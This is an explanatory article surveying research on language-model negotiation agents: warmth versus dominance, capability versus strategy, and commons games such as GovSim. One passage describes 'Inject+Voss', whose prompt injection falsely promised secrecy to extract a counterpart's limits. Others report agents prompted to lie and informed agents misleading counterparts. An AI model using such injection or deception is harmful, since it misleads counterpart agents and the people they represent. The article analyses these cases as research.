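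Counterpart satisfaction followed the same pattern. In the chair scenario, an agent that was 50 points warmer got a satisfaction rating about 0.25 higher across all negotiations, but only 0.01 higher in those that ended in a deal. The counterparts' satisfaction seems to have depended much more on getting a deal than on the agent's manner. These ratings came from language models, not people. In a separate check on 228 human negotiators, a model's estimates of their satisfaction correlated moderately with what they had reported (r = 0.58).

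These effects are large compared with the differences between agents. In the employment scenario, the standard deviation of the agents' average payoffs was 93 points, less than the 112 points associated with warmth. But the effects are small compared with the variation in payoffs between individual negotiations, of which warmth and dominance together explained 1% or less in every scenario.

### The arithmetic of impasse

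A hypothetical example shows why an agent with worse terms can still earn more. Suppose an agent negotiates over a surplus of 100 and gets nothing without a deal. A hard bargainer gets 70 whenever it reaches a deal, but reaches one only half the time. A friendlier agent gets 50 and reaches a deal nine times out of ten. On average they earn

0.5 × 70 = 35 and 0.9 × 50 = 45.

The hard bargainer would have to close more than 64% of its negotiations to do better than the friendlier agent. The other side averages 15 with the hard bargainer, compared with 45 with the friendlier agent.

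A good alternative to a deal can make hard bargaining the better strategy, because the agent loses less when talks fail. If an agent gets b when talks fail, the hard bargainer averages 35 + 0.5b and the friendlier agent 45 + 0.1b, so hard bargaining does better when b is above 25.

Real data from the rental scenario show the same trade-off. A completed contract was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average, compared with 500 for no deal, so an agent got about 2,200 points less when a negotiation failed. An agent that scores 50 points higher on warmth gets 90 points less per completed contract. To end up 226 points ahead overall, it has to complete about 13 more contracts in every 100.

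The counterpart's alternative also matters, because it affects how often the talks fail. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has much more power. A supplier with no other customer may put up with a rude buyer. The competition did not test this, because both sides in the chair scenario had a usable alternative and both sides in the contract scenarios would get the same 500 points if the talks failed.

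### The ruthless agent and the therapist

One participant submitted an agent called "The Art of the Deal", after Donald Trump's book, and prompted it to lie, make extreme demands, issue ultimatums and never show weakness. It scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed.

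In one negotiation, this agent was selling a chair that it could otherwise sell for only $40. It demanded $150. The buyer offered $125, which was already more than the store's price, but the agent called this too low and asked for $140. When the buyer went back to $120, the agent mocked the offer and refused to lower its price, so the buyer left.

Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt included instructions to build rapport, ask questions, name the other side's feelings and give compliments. The agent was also instructed to open with an extreme offer, never reveal its own limit, and use whatever it learned to get as much as possible. MIT Sloan reports that the agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

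As the seller in a chair negotiation, Therapist 2.0 also opened at $150. It then lowered its price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a small cushion included, which the buyer accepted. The buyer would have done better at the store unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to them.

Both agents opened with the same demand, but the friendly one was more polite and made concessions. Each agent negotiated only once, so it is unclear whether the politeness or the concessions kept the buyer talking.

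The chair regression gives a rough comparison of the two styles over many negotiations. For an agent with the ruthless agent's scores, it predicts a gain of about $43 per completed deal but only $25 per negotiation. For an agent with the therapist's scores, it predicts $40 per deal and $30 per negotiation. For an agent as warm as the therapist but with a dominance score of only 20, it predicts about $35 and $26. These are predictions for typical agents with those scores, not the two agents' actual results, but they suggest that warmth helps most when an agent also stands up for its own interests.

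Participants did not seem to expect this. The 157 who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing the results of the preliminary round.

### Why a warm tone is not a cooperative rule

The competition does not show that cooperative agents, in the sense used here, beat best-reply agents. Therapist 2.0 had no standard of joint benefit. Its prompt combined a warm tone with an instruction to take as much as it could, which is closer to the best-reply rule.

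The ruthless agent was not a best-reply agent either. It lost the deal because it followed an instruction to keep pushing, whatever the buyer was likely to do. A best-reply agent that expected the buyer to leave would have accepted $125, or even $41, rather than sell to the store for $40.

The scores also mix tone with strategy. The instructions for scoring dominance mentioned opening offers, the use of outside alternatives and responses to counteroffers, which affect an agent's offers as well as its wording. A prompt that asks for sympathy may also make a model concede sooner. Because people wrote their own prompts, warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully they were prepared. To isolate tone, an experimenter would have to keep the offers the same and change only the language around them.

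Vaccaro and colleagues found that a warm agent asked about 0.2 more questions per message, and expressed thanks about 0.15 more times, than an agent that scored 50 points lower on warmth. Thanking is purely a matter of tone, but asking questions may also help an agent learn what the other side wants and make more suitable offers.

The outcome also depends on how the counterpart decides what to accept. In a one-off negotiation, a best-reply agent accepts any deal that beats what it expects to get otherwise, and an insult doesn't change what the deal is worth. If every counterpart had followed this rule, tone could have affected the result only by changing what they expected to be offered next. Either the GPT-4o-mini agents reacted to tone directly, as people do, or the warm agents also made more acceptable offers. Newer models might react less to tone. In Smithline and colleagues' study, a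 rigid script called Tough exposed weaknesses in several commercial models, which suggests that some models give in to a stubborn counterpart instead of leaving.

Some of the most successful agents relied on something other than tone. Before making an offer, the overall winner, "NegoMate", had to analyse its role, priorities and limits, as well as its counterpart's likely interests, and keep this analysis hidden. It earned the most points in the contract scenarios and the second-highest satisfaction rating.

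"Inject+Voss" used *prompt injection*, which means sending a language model text that it mistakes for an instruction. It asked the counterpart to list its next three offers, up to its best and final one, and falsely promised that it would not be able to see them. One chair buyer replied with $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss immediately accepted the $120, which gave it the whole surplus. Inject+Voss came second for value claimed but was in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. This trick works on an honest counterpart whatever the tone, so a company has to protect its agent's private limits whether the agent is warm or cold.

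### When a refused offer costs little

Qian and colleagues studied bargaining without conversation, so the players differed only in their offers, not in their wording. Their chip-trading game, described earlier, compared 216 people with language models and self-interested Bayesian agents. Hard bargaining was associated with the best results in this game.

Each group had three players, who started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing exchanges, three each, which the other two could accept or decline. People received their gains from one of their two games in cash.

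| Player | How chips offered compared with chips requested | Typical response | Share of the possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent | Usually fewer offered | Often refused | 74–80% |
| Person | Roughly equal numbers | Refused more often than the models' offers | 54–69% |
| GPT-4o | Often more offered, up to five for one | Usually accepted | 54–69% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, made similarly generous offers but achieved only 42–45%. Both models sometimes proposed trades that would have left them worse off. For example, a player that gives up four 20-cent chips for one 50-cent green chip loses 30 cents. Prompting the model to generate several proposals and then choose among them did not substantially improve results.

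By making generous offers and trading early on modest terms, the models used up chips that they needed for better trades later. Qian and colleagues suggest that training the models on cooperative conversations may have caused this behaviour, but they did not test that explanation.

Aggressive offers could work in this game because a refusal did not end it. Suppose the hard bargainer in the impasse example gets a second, independent attempt after a refusal. It then reaches a deal 75% of the time and averages 52.5, while the friendlier agent reaches a deal 99% of the time but averages only 49.5. The extra attempt reverses the ranking. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, by contrast, a counterpart that walked away did not return.

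The Bayesian agents also faced ideal counterparts for this approach. They negotiated only with copies of themselves, which accepted any trade that gave them an immediate gain and could not take offence. People might have rejected the same offers to punish the proposer, even when accepting would have benefited them.

For the same reason, we can't use the study to estimate how much a generous model would lose to a tougher player. When one copy of GPT-4o gives too much to another, the group's total still includes the gift. If it gave the same amount to a Bayesian agent, the model's user would bear the loss. People and GPT-4o had almost the same joint results, but a company that chose between them on that basis would overlook this possible loss.

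### One issue or several

In theory, hard bargaining should work better when two sides are splitting a single sum than when they are negotiating several issues that they value differently. If the sum is 100, an even split gives each side 50. An agent that demands all 100 gets either 100 or nothing, so the demand is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of success.

Now suppose there are two issues. One is worth 70 to the agent and 30 to its counterpart, and the values are reversed for the other. If each side takes the issue it values more, both get 70. An agent that demands both issues risks losing that 70 to gain another 30, so the demand is worthwhile only if it has more than a 70% chance of success. Trading across issues makes a friendly deal more valuable, so an agent risks more and gains less by pressing for everything.

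The agents also have to discover this trade. If each refuses to say which issue matters more to it, they may split both issues evenly and get 50 each. An agent that asks questions and explains its priorities is more likely to find the better deal, although a strategic counterpart could use that information against it.

The results of the 2025 competition partly fit this expectation. Dominance raised an agent's average payoff only in the chair scenario, where price was the only issue, but it had no clear benefit in the table scenario, which also involved only a price. An extra 50 points of warmth was associated with a higher payoff, by about two thirds to three quarters of a standard deviation between agents in the two price scenarios and by more than a full standard deviation in the two contract scenarios. Completed contracts were worth nearly the same total whoever negotiated them, so better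 trades between issues can't explain much of the advantage of warmth. The larger loss from a failed negotiation is a more likely reason.

### What an agent owes its user and the other side

An agent that negotiates for someone is spending that person's money, so its first duty is to follow their instructions. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900. This probably satisfied the seller, but it committed the buyer to spending $400 more than they wanted. A high rate of completed deals is therefore a poor measure of a negotiating agent unless the agent also respects its user's limits.

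An agent can often treat the other side well without failing in its duty to its user. In the impasse example, the friendlier agent earned 10 more for its user and 30 more for the counterpart. A user who wants to keep a supplier for years may also gain from paying it a fair price. In such cases, the agent considers the other side's interests because doing so serves its user.

Generosity conflicts with the user's interests when the user gives something up and gets nothing in return. Suppose the agent buying the machine part knows that the supplier would accept 205 and that the two sides will never deal again. If it offers 240 because that is the Nash bargaining solution, it gives away 35 of the manufacturer's money. The manufacturer may be happy with that, but it should be the one to decide. Qian and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent's strategy reflects the intentions and risk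 tolerance of the person it represents, as well as how much it earns. The generous models in their game would be a concern by that standard, because they were told to maximise their own gains.

Agents may also do better if all of them show some restraint. In the sealed-bid game with private values, two honest traders each expected to gain 0.083, while two strategic traders each expected only 0.070. A developer whose agents often negotiate with each other could therefore make its users better off on average by making every agent honest. But an honest seller expected only 0.037 against a strategic buyer, so honesty would hurt users whenever they faced an agent from a developer with no such rule.

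A developer can limit an agent's methods without requiring it to give up any of the surplus. It could forbid the lies that the prompt in The Art of the Deal required and the false promise that Inject+Voss made, but still let the agent keep its user's limit secret, open with a high price and refuse a poor offer. This seems easier to justify to users than a fixed weight on the counterpart's payoff, because they would know their agent was working for them and the developer would not have to decide what counts as a fair price. These limits would not protect a counterpart that negotiates badly, such as the buyer who agreed to pay $126 for a chair when the store charged $120.

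Lawyers have long faced a similar problem because they act for one side but have obligations to others. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, October 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other party, before it sends its own agents to haggle for users. In one of the article's examples, the sale of a used bicycle, the buyer's and seller's agents might settle the price without checking with either person. A lawyer would normally need the client's approval to accept a settlement. An agent that can close the deal alone needs clearer instructions in advance, including how much of its user's money, if any, it may give up to be fair.

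## Does the agent's capability matter more than its strategy?

Every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition ran on the same small model. In a real market, the two sides may use models of very different strength, and a weak model can lose money in ways that look as if the other side exploited its cooperation.

Suppose a buying agent pays 270 for the machine part, 30 more than the Nash bargaining solution. It may have applied Nash's formula using a false report about the supplier's other customer. It may be a best-reply agent that wrongly predicted the supplier would refuse anything lower. Or it may be a weak model that failed to use the rival's offer of 280. The price is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it whether a cooperative rule caused the loss.

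A deal that leaves the agent's user worse off than no deal is easier to interpret, because neither rule would recommend it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the most capable. A company could prevent these losses by having a simple program check the profit before its agent signs.

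### Stronger agents create more value and take more of it

Capability also affects deals that benefit both sides. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. The researchers varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers, and by how much text the model could generate as reasoning before replying.

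Higher-rated models raised joint efficiency, but they also took more from weaker agents. Some current models are already strong enough that play has shifted from fair to what the researchers call exploitative. Differences in capability disrupted the treaty negotiations less than they did the other two games.

Suppose two weak agents create a surplus of 80 and get 40 each. One company switches to a stronger agent, which raises the total to 90 and takes 55. The joint payoff has risen, but the other company now gets 35 instead of 40, so the upgrade isn't a Pareto improvement. It isn't necessarily exploitation in the sense used here either, since the weaker agent may not have been following a cooperative or accommodating rule.

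*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capability did not always help. Its effect became irregular when competition was intense, and giving models more room to reason did not reliably improve their bargaining.

A high general rating also doesn't guarantee skill in negotiation. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate got more than twice the surplus of much larger models in new scenarios, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also held up against hostile counterparts, while general-purpose reasoning models often did badly against them.

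### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of capability with real goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting their users.

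The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in one of the all-Opus runs, and participants exchanged goods according to those deals.

The table shows the estimated effects of having the stronger model and of asking the agent to bargain aggressively. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero.

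| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as seller: price | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku as buyer: price | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions as seller: chance that an item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
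| Aggressive instructions as buyer: price | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of about $2.50 was substantial. In two runs, one seller's agent sold the same broken bike to the same buyer, for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku. The price estimates may slightly overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Anthropic could compare only completed deals, and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers and cheap sellers.

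Even here, capability worked partly through strategy, so the two are not entirely separate explanations. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Opus, the stronger model, opened higher without being told to be tougher.

The evidence on instructions is also weaker than the evidence on models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, and Claude judged from the interviews which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the $6 difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for asking prices. The higher asking prices may simply reflect more valuable items. But a high asking price can also be part of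 a tough strategy, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals almost equally, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The survey can't rule out that people noticed a little, but they clearly didn't notice reliably.

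This makes it hard for a company to learn from complaints that its agent is weak. A user who sold a bike for $38 has no reason to be unhappy unless they learn that another agent got $65 for it.

### What the agents didn't know about their users

An agent can bargain well and still make bad deals if it lacks accurate information about what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and then an agent traded on their behalf. They also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare their preferences with their agent's.

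An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, or about 27 out of 45. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would have been right half the time.

Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its user will prefer the book it would receive. If each agent has a 61% chance of being right and their errors are independent, both users gain in only 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Real swaps would probably turn out better, because agents can look for books their users strongly prefer.

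Anthropic found that missing information about users limited this market more than poor trading did. The problem affects both strategies, because a best-reply agent that misunderstands its user's preferences maximises the wrong payoff, and a cooperative agent that misunderstands both users' preferences misjudges which deal is fair.

The company then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These reruns are better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal because the researchers themselves changed the instructions. But an instruction about how to negotiate doesn't necessarily change the agent's decision rule, and the result applies only to the models and instructions tested.

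### Do current models play best replies?

To play a best reply, an agent has to predict what the other side will accept and use that prediction to its own advantage. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models could make the prediction but did not reliably use it to their advantage.

The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for these terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a list that ranked the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations in each condition, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025.

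When only the seller had this list, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. A seller that knows the buyer cares most about fast delivery should be able to gain from it, for example by offering to deliver in 15 days instead of 30 if the buyer pays $37,000 instead of $35,000.

The models had understood the list. Their written reasoning named the other side's priorities early and accurately. To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues measured two things about each new offer:

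- the *concession*, which is how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted; and
- the *own gain*, which is how far it moved towards what the agent itself valued most.

A seller that speeds up delivery and raises the price makes a concession and gains something in return, while one that leaves the price alone only makes the concession. The agents often made concessions that matched their beliefs about the counterpart, but did not consistently combine these with gains for themselves.

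This behaviour resembles a cooperative rule but isn't one, because a competent cooperative agent would have used the list to find trades that made both sides better off. When both agents had the list, their combined payoff rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, where 1 is one agent's payoff from its best possible contract. The final price also depended much more on the first price either side named than on the agents' priorities.

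The researchers then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The agents could describe a single trade but had trouble building a good contract from several trades.

Agents in the experiment had little reason to walk away. The lowest payoff each agent would accept was set at its payoff from the worst contract it could sign, so it could concede almost everything and still do better than with no deal. An agent with a good outside option might have conceded less.

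### When the side that knows less gets more

Newer models show a similar weakness in a simpler game. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents trade cheap groceries over up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price, under the same trading rule as the earlier sealed-bid game. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always worth making.

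In some negotiations, one agent knew both agents' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its counterpart's fell. Theory predicts that the informed agent can capture most of the surplus, but the uninformed agent got more than half of it with all five models.

| Model on both sides | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
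| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both agents knew both limits, buyers got between 50% and 56%, close to an even split. When one agent had more information than the other, it got the worse deal.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent moved towards it. Wrong guesses about the other side's limit don't explain the pattern, because the average price was about as far from the even split the uninformed agent would have expected as from the true even split.

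Using more capable models did not solve the problem. Uninformed buyers gained the most when both sides used one of the two Claude models and the least with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with only 9 billion parameters. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the Claude models to save money, which may have affected the results. But the pattern also appeared in models that reasoned before replying.

The informed agents seem to have tried to take advantage of what they knew and failed. Their payoffs alone might suggest generosity, but their messages suggest otherwise. A language model that saw both sides' limits rated their honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full openness even against their own interest. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually misled the other side without quite lying.

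Conceding could still have been a best reply in some of these negotiations. If the uninformed agent would have refused to move until the last round, the informed agent did better by conceding, as it would against a committed counterpart. A researcher could check this by replaying the same negotiations with the informed agent holding firm and counting how often the other agent conceded.

Training can help an agent get better deals but also make it less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found both effects when they trained agents using their profits as the reward. Training the buyer and seller together led to deals that favoured the seller and a lower total payoff than untrained agents achieved.

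### Nine models against a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu compared language models with an equilibrium more directly. In their game, a buyer knows how strong the demand for a product is, but the seller doesn't. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. The benchmark is a *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, in which each agent plays a best reply at every stage, given its beliefs, and updates them based on the other side's actions. For example, if the buyer refuses a large order, the seller may infer that demand is weak.

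The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. They gave the models the payoff formulas, the probabilities and both sides' discount factors but did not tell them what to offer. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before discounting for delay.

The agents were slower than best-reply agents should be, averaging 2.98 rounds compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If waiting reduces the value of a deal as much as the stated discount factors imply, this delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. Software agents can exchange several offers in a minute, so the real loss may be much smaller. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test.

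The most capable models took even longer than the least capable (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), but they achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0%. They seem to have found good contracts by trying and rejecting several proposals, so their results were closer to the equilibrium in value but further from it in speed.

Capability poorly predicted how the two sides divided the surplus. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. All the models played the same game with the same prompt, so these divisions can't all match the equilibrium.

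Among models from the same company, the stronger one tended to get more. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% from the same seller. This pattern did not hold across companies. As sellers against the other companies' best models, Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% and Google's kept 48%. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two companies' models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

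This limits what we can conclude from Project Deal. Opus and Haiku came from the same company, and Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two models from one company had an advantage. We can't tell from the result how Opus would have done against a strong model from a competitor.

### An instruction that did matter

In the same supply-chain study, the two sides' discount factors, which each agent's prompt gave, affected the division more than the choice of model did. They accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the study's factors explained. The model's capability, the buyer's type and who moved first together accounted for the other 10%.

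Rubinstein's model shows why patience can matter so much. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the surplus. Suppose its company sets the factor to 0.95 in the agent's prompt, although delay really costs the company as much as before. If the other side believes this number and responds to it as theory predicts, the first proposer gets

(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.69.

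The company gains 0.16 by making its agent more patient than the company itself is, without using a better model. Liang and Xu found that the best setting differed by role and by model, so a company can't just choose the highest one. In practice, the other side would also have reason to doubt a setting that the company can change freely.

How the agents communicated also affected the outcome. When they could exchange only numerical offers, the buyer's share with GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the split with two of Google's models shifted towards the seller.

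These results are compatible with the small effect of instructions in Project Deal. An instruction to "negotiate hard" doesn't specify what to offer, so the model may make much the same offers as before. A discount factor that both sides know changes the game each agent believes it is playing. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that general advice about style often matters less than the model, but not the broader claim that strategy matters less.

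### Separating capability from the decision rule

An experimenter can start by removing the need to predict, telling the agent exactly how much its counterpart will take in the shared-resource game from earlier. If the counterpart takes 2, 3 and 5 units in three separate games, a best-reply agent takes 5, 4.5 and 3.5 respectively, while an unconditional cooperator takes 3 each time. A model that can't do the calculation will probably give answers that fit neither pattern.

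Next, the agent has to predict how much the counterpart will take and state its prediction before it chooses. Suppose it predicts 5 and takes 3 itself, but the counterpart also takes 3. The agent earns 18, which is 2.25 less than the 20.25 it would have earned with a correct prediction and a best reply.

This loss has two parts. The agent's best reply to its prediction was 3.5, which would have earned 3.5 × 5.5 = 19.25. It lost 1 by predicting wrongly and another 1.25 by not playing its best reply to that prediction. If it also took 3 in every game where it knew the counterpart's choice, it probably gave up the 1.25 by following a cooperative rule. If its earlier answers were erratic, the 1.25 was more likely a mistake.

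For full negotiations, the experimenter could create four agents by combining a strong and a weak model with each of the two rules. A separate program should calculate which deals to offer and accept, because instructing a model to follow a rule isn't enough, as the written trade plans in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment showed. The model should read the other side's messages, estimate what that side wants and write the replies. All four agents should face the same counterparts, including stubborn ones and copies of themselves.

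Suppose the strong model earns 60 with the best-reply rule and 55 with the cooperative rule, while the weak model earns 45 and 25. The strong model then earns 5 less by cooperating, and the weak model earns 20 less. Much of the weak model's loss would come from cooperating badly, for example by believing false reports, rather than from cooperation itself. If the weak model earned 40 instead of 25 with the cooperative rule, both models would lose 5 by cooperating, and using a better model would not reduce that loss.

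Even this design can't show in general whether capability or strategy matters more, because the answer depends on how much the two models differ and how much the two rules differ. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the strongest and smallest models in their range, while a request to bargain harder may change an agent's offers only slightly. A fair comparison should include models from several developers, with pairs that a company would choose between. The experimenter should also give every agent its user's exact preferences, so that an agent that doesn't know what its user wants isn't mistaken for a weak or generous bargainer.

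## What happens when several agents share a resource or can sign contracts?

Adding agents makes cooperation more valuable and harder to sustain. In the earlier two-agent resource game, each unit was worth 12 minus the total taken. However many agents play, their best joint plan is still to take 6 units in total. An extra unit lowers the value of all 6 units by 1, but the agent that takes it bears only its share of that loss, which is 3 with two agents and 0.6 with ten. A best-reply agent therefore has less reason to hold back when there are more agents.

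If n best-reply agents play one round, each takes 12/(n + 1) units. Grim trigger is the threat to abandon cooperation forever after one deviation. The last column shows how patient agents must be for this threat to keep them all cooperating.

| Agents | Payoff each, all best-reply | Payoff each, all cooperative | Share of possible joint payoff that best-reply agents reach | Lowest discount factor for grim trigger |
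|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 33% | 0.75 |

One defector harms everyone else. If four of five agents take their cooperative share of 1.2 units, the fifth does best by taking 3.6, which earns it 12.96 and cuts the others' payoffs from 7.2 to 4.32 each. That is still slightly more than the equilibrium payoff of 4, so one defector does not exploit the group in the sense used here. With two defectors, the three remaining cooperators earn 3.36 each, less than they would at the equilibrium.

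Punishing the defector also hurts the cooperators, because they can't make the resource less valuable for the defector alone. If the four cooperators retaliated by taking 2 units each, as they would at the equilibrium, everyone would earn 4. In each such round, the defector would earn 3.2 less than under full cooperation, and the four others would together earn 12.8 less.

### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests how language models share a resource in a simulation called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In one scenario, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.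 Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

The group can take half the fish each month without shrinking the stock. From a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons instead. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, so the group has to limit its next catch to 30 tons, or 6 each, to fill it again. The defector gains 10 tons and then loses 4, while each of the others loses 4. If only two agents shared the lake and one took 10 tons too much, that agent would lose all 10 the following month.

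The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 12 simulated months. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

The other eight models in the main comparison never made the resource last the full year, and most of them emptied it in about a month. Each agent in a group that does this gets 20 tons, compared with 120 from a year of sustainable fishing. These models are all old now, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

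Talking helped the agents avoid overusing the shared resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models with survival rates above 10%, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. About 54% of their statements were negotiation, 45% were information, and only 1% were excuses or punishments, so these groups seem to have relied much more on agreement than on threats.

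The researchers also tested whether a group could handle a selfish member. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was instructed to maximise its own profit and had no information about the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average gain per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. With 15 runs in each condition, the survival rates differ by only three runs, which could be chance, but the drop in earnings is less likely to be. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others talked to it.

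Some of the failures came from poor calculation. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch outside a group, even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers based this sentence on *universalization*, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the improvement may have come more from the number than from the moral reasoning.

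*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise suggests that agents may overuse the resource because they can't predict the long-term consequences. More recent work gives the groups institutions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a GovSim commons and cites other recent experiments with elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

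We can't tell from the original GovSim results whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less. Better reasoning could increase or reduce cooperation. A model that correctly calculates the sustainable limit will avoid emptying the lake by mistake, but it may also calculate that taking 20 tons once leaves it 6 tons ahead. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling every agent the limit and comparing how often models exceed it with reasoning on and off.

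### Welfare Diplomacy

In some games, it is easier to retaliate against a particular player than it is when players share a lake. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around Europe to capture supply centres. The first player to capture 18 centres wins the original game, but the adaptation has no outright winner and ends after a fixed number of years. At the end of each year, players receive one point for every centre they hold beyond their number of military units, so a player with five centres and two units gets three points. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

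Players do best if they all disarm, but a disarmed player is easy to attack. The researchers proved two theorems about simplified versions of the game.

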